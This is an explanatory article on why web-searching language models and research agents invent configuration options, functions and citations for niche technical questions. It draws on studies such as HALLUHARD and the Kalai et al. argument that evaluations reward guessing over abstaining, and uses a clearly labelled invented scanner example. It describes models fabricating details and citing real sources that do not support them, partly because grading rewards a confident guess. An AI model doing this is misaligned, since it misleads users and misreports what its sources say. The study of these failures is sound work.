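# Invented steps and sources in AI answers to niche technical questions researched on the web

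## How a model researches a technical question, and where errors enter

A language model learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of it. Many models can now also search the web, sending queries, reading the results and citing pages in their answers. Search removes many errors, but a model can still hallucinate, which means stating as fact something that neither the sources it has read nor reliable knowledge supports. It can combine a correct finding, from a forum or manual for instance, with a detail that no source contains, and cite a page for both. If it keeps searching, it may base its next queries on that detail.

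The risk is greatest with niche questions, such as those about old hardware, minor software packages or unusual repairs, whose answers appear in few places on the web and were rare in the model's training data. A niche subject may have only one forum thread and a manual, so the model is less likely to find a page that contradicts a wrong detail than it would be on a popular subject.

### From the question to the cited answer

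Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the basic cycle. The model decides whether to search, Anthropic's software runs the search and returns the results (sometimes several times), and the model writes an answer with citations. In the guide's example, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date", receives a Wikipedia page, and answers with the date and the town, Petoskey, Michigan. The citation includes a link and an excerpt from the page, which the software limits to 150 characters. In this example, the excerpt contains the date but ends before any birthplace. The town is correct, but a reader would have to open the page to check it.

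A model may write parts of an answer without searching. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude answers directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as coding concepts. A line in a configuration file looks much like a coding concept, so a technical answer can mix lines the model has just read with lines it remembers, all in the same confident prose.

Searching and reading are also separate steps. A search engine typically returns addresses, titles and snippets (short extracts from the pages). OpenAI's guide *Web search* lists three actions a model can take, which are running a search, opening a page, and looking for a passage within a page. Developers can limit how much of the results reaches the model, and in newer versions of Anthropic's tool the model can write code that filters the results before it reads them. Some research agents hand each page to a second model. The survey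 *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes one such agent, WebThinker, in which an auxiliary model summarises a page according to why the agent clicked on it. These methods save money and space, but any of them can drop a sentence the answer depends on. OpenAI also notes that models often consult more pages than they cite, so the citations do not show the whole process.

In the simplest arrangement, a model passes the question to the search tool and answers from the top results without planning. OpenAI has described this arrangement as suited to quick lookups. A more capable model looks at the results and decides whether to search again. According to Anthropic, a single fact usually takes one to three searches and comparative research ten or more.

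A deep research agent plans, searches and summarises over many rounds, then writes a report with citations. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. OpenAI's *Deep research* guide mentions hundreds of sources and runs that take tens of minutes. Users of Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* can review and change the research plan before the agent starts. The recorded sequence of plans, searches, pages and interim summaries is called the agent's trajectory, and an error can enter it long before the agent writes the final report.

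Errors arise differently in these agents because they read their own writing. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a paper about a platform where people annotate research agents' work, prints one agent's instructions. They allow the agent to summarise its earlier turns, keeping the details it selects as important, and later turns work from the updated history. If a false detail gets into that summary, nothing distinguishes it from the real findings.

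Dividing the work among several agents changes where errors can enter. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and sends out subagents, which search in parallel, look for gaps, refine their queries and return condensed findings. After the research, a separate agent goes through the report and the documents to find the places to cite. Anthropic presents this step as the way to attribute claims properly. Because a sentence can be written before its citation is added, the step works only if the citing agent leaves a sentence uncited when no document supports it.

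### An invented example: the obsolete scanner

The following case is made up, including the name of the option.

A user asks how to make an obsolete scanner work on a current Linux release. The model searches and opens a forum post by someone who got the same scanner working on an older release by adding its identification number to a configuration file. It then finds and opens the manual, which names the right configuration file. So far everything is correct. The model then concludes that the file also needs the line `legacy_wake=on` and cites the manual for this, but neither the post nor the manual contains this option. Next it searches for errors that `legacy_wake` causes and opens the documentation of a fax program that has a similar option. It takes the resemblance as confirmation and gives the user an answer that cites the forum post and the manual.

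### Names for the errors

The line `legacy_wake=on` is an invented step, meaning an instruction, command, option or function that does not exist or does not work as stated. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of hallucination in conversations of several turns, counts three kinds of invented steps in computer code: commands that install packages nobody has published, imports of packages or functions that do not exist, and calls to nonexistent functions or with nonexistent arguments. One of its examples, similar to the scanner case, calls a real Python function for reading data, `json.loads`, with an argument named `ignore_comments` that the function does not accept. The error is easy to miss because everything around it is genuine.

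The citation is a separate error. The manual exists and the link to it works, but the manual does not support the claim attached to it, which makes this a content-grounding failure. A reference failure occurs when the cited source cannot be found or its details are wrong, as would have happened if the model had cited a nonexistent "Legacy Scanner Handbook" or given the real manual a wrong title. Fan and colleagues check for both and count a claim as hallucinated if either check fails. A user can detect many reference failures by clicking the link, but has to read the manual to discover that an option is missing from it.

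Misattribution is a milder error, in which the model credits a claim to a source that does not support it, although another source it retrieved does. An answer that cited the manual for the identification number, which came from the forum post, would have made this error, but the instruction would still be sound. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audit whole research runs in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* and check claims in two rounds. They first compare a claim with the pages cited for it and then, if those do not support it, with everything the agent retrieved. A claim supported only in the second round counts as misattributed, and one supported in neither counts as fabricated. Both would be content-grounding failures in the scheme of Fan and colleagues, so a high rate of those can mean misplaced citations, invented options or both.

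The search for errors that `legacy_wake` causes is an example of propagation, in which a later action or claim rests on an earlier hallucination. The query is sensible on its own, which fits Zhan and colleagues' definition of the category as a planned step that is locally plausible but built on claims the agent had hallucinated. Further searching may not correct the mistake, because search engines return near matches. The fax program's documentation was only a near match, but it passed as confirmation. Early versions of Anthropic's agents sometimes searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

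Two other failures, retrieval errors and abstention, can also leave the user's scanner unfixed. A retrieval error occurs when the model never finds the right page, for instance because the forum post sat far down the results. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that the company's early research agents consistently chose content farms, which are sites written to rank high in search results, over authoritative but lower-ranked pages such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. The company added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped. For obsolete hardware, a personal blog may be the only source that has the answer. Fan and colleagues exclude retrieval errors from their definition of hallucination. This is fair, because a model that misses the forum post and reports that it found no solution, which is called abstention, has searched badly but invented nothing.

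In the other failure, the model accurately repeats a false claim from a page. If the forum poster had invented `legacy_wake` himself and the model had copied it and cited the post, the user would get the same useless line, but with an accurate citation.

### Supported and true

A claim is supported if its source states or implies it. The claim about `legacy_wake` is true if the option exists and has the effect described in the answer. A supported claim can still be false. For example, a forum post can support a fix that was wrong from the start, or one that worked on the older release but fails on the current one. A claim can also be true without support from its cited source. The scanner's driver might accept an undocumented `legacy_wake` option, which would satisfy the user, but citing the manual for it would still be a content-grounding failure.

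Studies of citations generally measure whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, because a grader can check support by reading, while testing a repair instruction may require a scanner and several hours. Zhan and colleagues compare claims with the pages that the agent retrieved, so an agent that faithfully copied a false post would pass. They also accept reasonable inferences and common knowledge in the agent's interim notes and instruct the grader to favour "supported" in doubtful cases, which should lower the error count. Tests of code come closer to measuring truth, since they can check directly whether a package contains a given function.

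### Atomic claims and machine judges

One sentence of the scanner answer could say that the driver reads a certain file, that the file needs the identification number, and that the file needs `legacy_wake=on`. Two of these claims are right and one is wrong. Researchers therefore break answers into atomic claims, which are single statements that someone can check separately.

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and grade the claims in ten answers about research papers. There were a little over 120 claims, and the work took around ten hours. Because checking by hand is so slow, an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's output, does most of the grading. The judge in *HALLUHARD* extracts the claims and searches for evidence in up to five rounds. It fetches a few pages in full, including PDFs, and selects roughly 1,500 words of relevant text. It then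 grades separately whether the reference is correct and whether the content matches.

Judges need full pages because snippets mislead them as easily as they mislead the models being tested. An earlier, widely used judge, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), uses only snippets. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is deep in a page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues expect this to be worst for niche and highly technical statements. The two students agreed on whether sources supported the content for 92.5% of claims. The new judge matched their consensus on 87.9%, and SAFE matched it on 81.8%. Ten answers are a small sample, but disagreement of that size is a reason for caution when two models score a few points apart.

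### Four ways to count one answer

Suppose the finished scanner answer contains ten atomic claims, nine of which are supported. The model took six actions to produce it, running three searches and opening three pages.

| Unit | What counts as an error | Scanner example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The cited source does not support it | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Link | The cited page does not exist | 0 of 2 (0%) |
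| Response | It contains at least one invented step | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Action | It rests on an earlier hallucination | 2 of 6 (33%) |

All four rates correctly describe the same piece of work, but a reader can't reliably convert one into another, even knowing how long the answers are. If each claim has a probability *p* of being unsupported, and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5% per claim and twenty claims, that is 64% of answers. Real errors probably cluster, since one false premise tends to lead to others, and clustering at the same rate per claim would leave more answers free of errors.

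Studies sometimes combine different units in one average. Fan and colleagues grade answers on law, medicine and research papers claim by claim, sampling up to five claims from each answer. They grade code by the whole response, because a function that looks nonexistent in isolation may be defined a few lines earlier. Their overall average combines the three per-claim rates with the per-response rate for code. In the other three subjects, the judge extracts only claims that come with a reference, so the count would miss an invented fact without a citation.

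Rates per action need the most care because research runs are long. Zhan and colleagues divide fabricated and misattributed claims by all claims, and propagated actions, which rest on an earlier hallucination, by all actions. The twenty runs that their human annotators examined averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims each. If one action in a hundred were propagated, a run of that length would contain one or two such actions on average. Even one can send an agent to look for confirmation in the manual of a fax program.

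## Why models fill gaps: theory and its predictions

Neither the forum post nor the manual in the scanner example contained `legacy_wake=on`, so the line came from the model. Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech give the most developed account of why a model writes such a line instead of stopping at what it has found. They argue that the first stage of training makes false statements about rare facts likely, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presented this argument as a preprint, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised it for the journal *Nature* and added experiments.

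### Writing a valid statement and recognising one

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict a large collection of text. This produces a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will generate some falsehoods even if the collection contains no errors.

Their proof links generating statements to classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The proof treats a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold there is 1/364. The result is

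generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their true share of the text it is learning to imitate.

The sorter can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts an error, the model gave that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates the accepted error at least twice as often as it appears there. If the sorter rejects a valid statement, the model gave that statement too little probability. A calibrated model still gives its low-probability statements about the right total probability. Since few of those statements are valid, most of that total goes to errors.

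Suppose the sorter misjudges 25% of statements about birthdays. Each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The model must then generate errors at least 49% of the time, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

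### Facts that appear once

Some statements are easy to sort because they follow a pattern, as spelling does, or appear many times in the training text, as the capital of France does. The birthdays of obscure people follow no pattern and may appear once, in an obituary, or never. Two of the four researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must hallucinate about such arbitrary facts, whatever its architecture and however clean its data.

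The later papers extend the result to models that receive questions and can abstain. Roughly, a base model's hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once help estimate how many are missing from the training data, though the model may reproduce those it was trained on perfectly. Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate, which also works for counting birds. If 20 of 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

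The full bound subtracts 2/|E|, δ and a term that depends on the number of training examples *N*, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*. This last term is about half a percentage point for a billion examples, 12 points for a million and more than 90 points for ten thousand. The theorem can therefore describe a whole training collection, but it gives no useful figure for one small subject such as obsolete scanners.

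It also assumes that the facts are random and independent, that each has a single wording, and that users' questions resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. Technical details only partly fit the first assumption. A scanner's identification number is as arbitrary as a birthday, but option names follow conventions, and a model can follow those conventions and still produce a name the driver doesn't accept.

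Invented sources fit the theory less well. Publications tend to appear many times, on their authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so few should appear only once. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor internal representation, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The bound is only a minimum, so these errors don't contradict it, but it doesn't explain them.

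### Why further training does not remove the guessing

Further training could teach a model to say that it does not know, but most tests favor guessing because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If the test deducts 3 points for each error, the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, and the model does better to abstain. In general, if a test deducts *L* points for each error, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*).

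| Cost of an error | Guessing pays above | Value of a 20% guess | Value of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −3.0 |

(The preprint gives the cost for the 75% threshold as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.)

Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail. If a grader marked the scanner answer as a whole, a response that gave the right file and identification number but admitted that something was still missing would score zero. Adding `legacy_wake=on` would give it a chance of scoring one.

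Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give a wrong answer the same score as an admission of uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. The tenth test, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how their answers are scored. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 3, it would average about −2.10 points and GPT-5-mini about −0.46. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini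 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test was due to abstaining.

In February 2026 the researchers also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models, including from 49% to 42% in GPT-5. When the question stated the penalty for an error, the remedy raised every model's score, even at a penalty of zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

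These experiments measure the incentive but not its effect on training, because they didn't compare a model trained under plain grading with one trained under penalties. The claim that popular tests keep models hallucinating therefore rests on an inference about how developers choose between models. That inference is reasonable, but GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy.

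### What carries over to search

The minimum error rate for one-off facts does not apply to a search-augmented model, because a fact missing from the training text may be on the first page of search results. The general proof allows retrieved pages to be treated as part of the question, but the resulting bound would still depend on users' questions, with those pages included, resembling the training text.

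The scoring argument applies unchanged to models that search the web, because it concerns how answers are graded, not where the model gets its information. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever search fails to yield a confident answer. This may happen often with niche questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, adds that better search will never bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions are inherently unanswerable.

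### Objections and replies

Several writers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable, some of them from proofs about functions that no program can compute. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. This is consistent with their theorem, which makes errors unavoidable only for calibrated models, because such a system would be badly calibrated. The reply is of little practical help, since the system would abstain on nearly every niche question. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) instead disputes that the proofs have practical implications. A proof that every model fails on some inputs does not show how often users send those inputs.

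Another objection, noted in *Innovation* (2026), is that the original framework of Kalai and Vempala has no standard of truth beyond the training documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct instruction found only in a scanner manual. The 2025 preprint had already loosened this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, without requiring a particular standard of validity.

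The researchers concede that users rarely state how confident an answer should be, so tests with explicit penalties differ from ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting answers into "correct, wrong or abstain" leaves out hedged answers. For a repair question, a hedged answer such as "the file is right, but a further option may be necessary" is often the most useful one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the preprint, Vempala called the work entirely theoretical. Experiments in the *Nature* paper have since tested the scoring argument. The paper also cites an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between one-off facts and hallucination.

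### How a page and a trained-in pattern combine

The theory so far treats an answer as a single guess, but the scanner answer combined details the model had found with one it invented. A model chooses each word using everything in its context (the question, the retrieved pages and its own earlier text) together with patterns from training. The manual made the right file name likely. Many similar instructions then give a line to add. No page supplied that line, so the model produced one that resembled lines in its training text.

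*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains such errors by associations between pieces of text. In one of its examples, a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John" and contributes to a wrong answer. The same account covers conflicts between a web page and the training text. If the training text contains many instructions for an older Linux release, those associations favour the old procedure even when the page the model retrieved describes the new one. On this view, the stronger association wins, so a single forum post is less likely to determine the answer than a widespread convention.

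When sources conflict, the model at least has a correct statement to copy, but often the pages don't include the missing detail at all. *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, assesses separately whether the documents are enough to infer the answer and whether the response is correct, an abstention or a hallucination. Relevant pages can still be insufficient. The forum post covered the right scanner and the manual named the right file, but together they did not show how to make the scanner work on the current release.

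When the pages it finds don't contain enough information, a model can abstain or answer correctly from training. If it answers from training, any citation it adds is likely to be wrong. Each of the three grades applies to a whole response, so an answer that takes the file name from a page and the option from training counts as one hallucination, and the grade does not show which part came from the page.

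### Why an early error persists

Once the invented option is in the model's context, it can affect what follows. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. In a separate check, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Both models are old, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the finding shows that a model may support a wrong answer with claims it can recognise as false in another setting. Such claims come from commitment to an earlier statement rather than a lack of knowledge.

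Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) later tested longer tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, giving models both the knowledge and the plan they needed so that only the execution could go wrong. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Context length did not fully explain this effect, and larger models were no less prone to it, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

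A research agent, by contrast, has to find the knowledge and make the plan itself, and new pages can contradict its mistakes. Its errors can also propagate, which self-conditioning doesn't cover. Even if an early error made no later step less accurate, an agent that took it as a premise would be working on the wrong problem.

### Errors over many steps

The formula for the claims in an answer also applies to the steps of a run. If each step independently has a probability *q* of error, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is again 64% for twenty steps at 5%. The human-checked runs in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* averaged 155 actions, and at 1% per step a run of that length would contain at least one error 79% of the time. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of steps at which the chance of an error reaches one half, from about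 69 to about 138.

The formula's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose the error rate is 5% per step until the first error and 20% afterwards. The chance of at least one error in twenty steps is still 64%, because the higher rate applies only after an error has occurred. But the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.1, all in the same 64% of runs. An auditor who averaged over all steps would measure an error rate of roughly 10%, put it into the formula and wrongly conclude that 89% of runs contain an error.

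The formula also ignores corrections. If an agent caught and removed half of its errors before using them, the 64% would fall to 40%. If it caught 87% of them, as GPT-4 did in the snowballing study, the figure would fall to about 12%. To achieve this, the agent would have to check every step as if it were a new question and remove the errors it found.

Many errors also do no harm. An agent may get the scanner's release year wrong without affecting the repair. If each of twenty steps has a 5% chance of error and only one error in five matters to the answer, the chance of at least one damaging error is about 18%. To apply the formula to a real agent, one needs to know how errors cluster, how many the agent corrects and how many reach the instructions.

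### Predictions

Without search, a model should make more errors on subjects that appear less often in its training text. Comparing niche items with fabricated ones, which no training text describes, can show whether slight exposure helps or only makes a model more likely to guess.

Search should help most when a page contains the whole answer. When the pages are relevant but incomplete, models should make more errors on the details the pages omit than on those they cover, and the citations should often lead to real pages that do not support the claims. If models made as many errors on both kinds of detail, poor reading would be a better explanation than gap-filling.

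Stating a penalty for errors should make models abstain more often, as it did on SimpleQA. It should also do so when a search has found only part of an answer.

If early errors cause later ones, runs with an early error should contain more later errors than runs of the same length without one. That comparison alone would not prove causation, because a hard question can cause both. A better test would be to plant a false detail in some runs but not others. Fresh-context checks could test whether commitment to earlier statements is part of the problem. If it is, a model that sees only a claim and its source should catch errors that the same model misses when it rereads its own research.

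## Controlled tests of niche questions with and without search

In *HALLUHARD*, published in February 2026, Fan and colleagues measured how much search helps by giving two models the same questions with and without a search tool and grading both sets of answers in the same way. Search halved one model's average error rate and cut the other's by a little under a third. It eliminated most of the invented sources, but both models still cited real sources for claims those sources did not support.

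### The questions and conversations

The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Of the legal questions, 200 come from an earlier study of legal research software and 50 imitate bar exam questions. GPT-5-mini, a language model, wrote the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical questions from guidelines. Fan and colleagues chose papers and guidelines old enough that the models could have been trained on them. Half of the papers are obscure, with 5 to 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000.

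Each opening question starts a three-turn conversation. A second language model plays the user by reading the conversation so far and writing the next question. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations, which the judge can then check.

On the test's website, Fan and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks what hallucination is and then how to test for it. The model's answer recommends SimpleQA and describes its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. As with `legacy_wake=on`, the source is real and one detail is wrong. The citation is correct, but the cited paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

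Some of the questions are not niche in the sense that few pages answer them. One published example asks how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. Many textbooks explain this, even if the question came from an obscure paper. Such a question is hard because the answer must make detailed claims and give a source for each.

A programming example is closer to the scanner question. It asks for five libraries in the Scala language that implement a gossip protocol, which computers in a cluster use to pass information to one another. The wording implies that five exist, so a model that can name only three real ones may invent two more.

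### How much search helped

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues graded 100 conversations in each of law, research and medicine, with at most five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. In programming they graded all 200 conversations, or 600 responses per model. The two models they tested both with and without search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, came out in late 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The two tested models had these hallucination rates:

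| Subject and unit | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, claims | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers, claims | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines, claims | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming, responses | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

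Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where both models had done worst without it. In law, Opus improved by about 12 points, while GPT-5.2-thinking got worse by 2.1 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points if every claim is independent, and larger in practice because claims from the same conversation tend to share mistakes.

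Adding search to Opus lowered the average more than switching from a smaller model to Opus did. Without search, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, averaged 79.5%, which was 19.5 points higher than Opus. Search lowered Opus's average by another 29.8 points. Newer and larger models generally did better within each company's range, but every model averaged at least 50% without search.

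The comparison has two limits besides the age of the models. It covers only two models, because the judge could not open the links that Gemini's search tool returned and the open-weight models had no built-in search. Also, only the opening question is the same with and without search, because the simulated user responds to what the model has just written. A more detailed answer can therefore lead to a more demanding follow-up.

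### Real sources that do not support the claim

For research papers, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content-grounding failures separately. The two overlap because a claim whose source does not exist also has no support. The last row of the table is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference-failure rate, which gives the share of claims that cited a real source correctly but went beyond what it supports.

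| Share of claims about research papers | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content-grounding failure | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Real source that does not support the claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, the last row barely changes with search. The model cited far fewer nonexistent papers, but about as many real papers that do not support the claim. It did become somewhat better at matching claims to papers. Among claims with a correct reference, the share without support fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from about 74% to 24% for Opus.

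Fan and colleagues suggest that the models could not read much of what they cited. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models in this test could not open PDFs from the links they found, although the judge could. A model might have seen only a paper's abstract and written a claim about its methods, which the judge then compared with the full text. This fits the gap-filling account, in which a model that finds a relevant but incomplete page supplies the rest. The experiment does not separate details in the abstract from details found only in the full paper, so it can't rule out that the models also misread the text they had.

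The same explanation may partly account for why Claude Opus did better than GPT-5.2-thinking. Opus cited many more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to use because they are ordinary web pages that a model can read in full, while GPT-5.2-thinking retrieved more research papers. Manuals for old hardware are often PDFs too, and a model that sees only a snippet of one has the same problem GPT-5.2-thinking had with research papers.

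### Programming

Programming answers seldom cite sources, so this part of the test measures only invented steps. The judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, flags a response if it finds an invented step in the installation commands, imports or function calls. It stops checking each category after one error, so a response with one wrong argument counts the same as one with ten invented functions.

With search, the share of faulty responses fell from 32.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking and rose from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus. With 600 responses in each condition, the standard error of the Opus difference is about 2.6 points if all the responses are independent. Three responses from the same conversation probably are not independent, which would make the uncertainty greater. The 3.3-point rise is therefore no evidence that search made Opus worse, and there is also no evidence that search helped it.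 The fall for GPT-5.2-thinking is more than six times its standard error, so it would be hard to attribute to chance.

Most of Opus's rise came from Elixir, a less widely used language, where its rate went from 23.3% to 32.0%. With only about 150 responses per language, the standard error of a difference between two samples is about 5 points. One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that Opus rarely searched, since Claude models tend to answer questions about coding concepts directly.

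Python had the lowest error rate, or tied for the lowest, in 16 of the 17 model configurations. GPT-5, for example, produced a faulty response 28.7% of the time in Python and 63.3% of the time in Scala. Fan and colleagues see this pattern as possible further evidence that models hallucinate more about niche subjects, since the web has far more Python code than Elixir or Scala code.

The difference may have other causes. A request for five libraries is harder to satisfy in a language with fewer libraries. Small languages also have less documentation, so the judge may flag a real function because it can't find a page about it. The judge does not run the code, and Fan and colleagues report human checks of its grading for research papers and law, but not for programming.

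Within programming, wrong function calls outnumbered wrong imports and installation commands. Fan and colleagues point out that function names and paper titles recur all over the web, while a function's exact behaviour or a paper's details often appear only in the full text. If so, models will tend to invent these details even when they get the name right.

### Later turns and longer reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues found in longer tasks. As evidence, Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from a first answer about research papers appeared again later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20.5%), while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (3.9%). The lowest share among the seven configurations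 was 3.7%.

These repetitions show that errors carry over from one answer to the next, but most of the wrong references did not return. An earlier mistake could still influence an answer without appearing again. Questions also change during a conversation, and a follow-up that asks for more detail may simply be harder.

In programming, the error rate fell in later turns. Conversations that began with a request to build something narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual input, which left less room for invention. Changes in the questions could also partly explain why the error rate rose in the other subjects.

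Reasoning before answering reduced hallucination in some models but not others. In law without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off and on 28.8% at the lowest reasoning setting. The rate rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, then fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings. Across all subjects, DeepSeek's model had an average hallucination rate of 76.8% in its reasoning version and 75.8% in its version without reasoning.

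Longer reasoning also led to answers with more citations. The number of different references among Opus's sampled claims rose from 734 at low effort to 1,073 at high effort. The judge takes at most five claims from each answer, so its error rate does not reflect the answer's length. At the same error rate per claim, an answer with twice as many claims contains twice as many errors.

### Obscure items and made-up ones

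In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues tested whether models can recognize questions beyond their ability. They wrote 350 short questions in five fields. For art and research papers, they compared real but obscure items with invented ones, using the same question templates for both. The obscure artworks were by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and the obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations. A model might have to give the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, or say who wrote an invented paper.

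The models hallucinated more about the obscure items and abstained more often on the made-up ones. Slight exposure thus seems to make a model more likely to answer without giving it enough knowledge to answer correctly. Fan and colleagues suggest that a fabricated title leaves no consistent trace in the training text, so the model treats it as unknown. An obscure title leaves some trace, so a guess has a chance of being right, and ordinary grading rewards guessing in that situation. On the website, they add that the model treats questions about obscure titles as answerable and fills in the missing specifics with likely ones.

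By this account, a model is more likely to invent an answer about an obsolete scanner than about one that never existed. Its training data may include the maker's name, the driver's name and many configuration files for similar devices, which is enough to produce a plausible configuration line but not to determine whether the driver accepts it.

Alternatively, a model could reject a question only because the name in it sounds made up. One question in the experiment is about the elevation of "Mount Everbriar", which sounds like a place in a fantasy novel. Using the same templates controls for the wording of the question but not for the style of the name. Invented titles closely modelled on real ones would give a stricter test.

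GPT-5.2-thinking abstained much more than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. All the models abstained more on these short questions than in the long conversations. When a question asks only for a date, a model that lacks it has little else to write, but a long answer can include a guess among several correct paragraphs.

### What a rate of 30% means

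Opus's average of 30.2% with search mixes two units, and its three per-claim rates measure whether the cited source fully supports the claim. A true claim can lack that support, so the average does not mean that 30% of what Opus wrote was false.

The grading is strict. When grading answers in law, the judge must fail any sentence that its source only partly supports, such as one that makes three points when the source covers two. Fan and colleagues describe the instructions for research and medicine as similar. Every detail of the reference must also match. In one case the judge rejected a physics article that the human graders accepted, because the citation gave its last page as 644 and the publisher's record gave 645.

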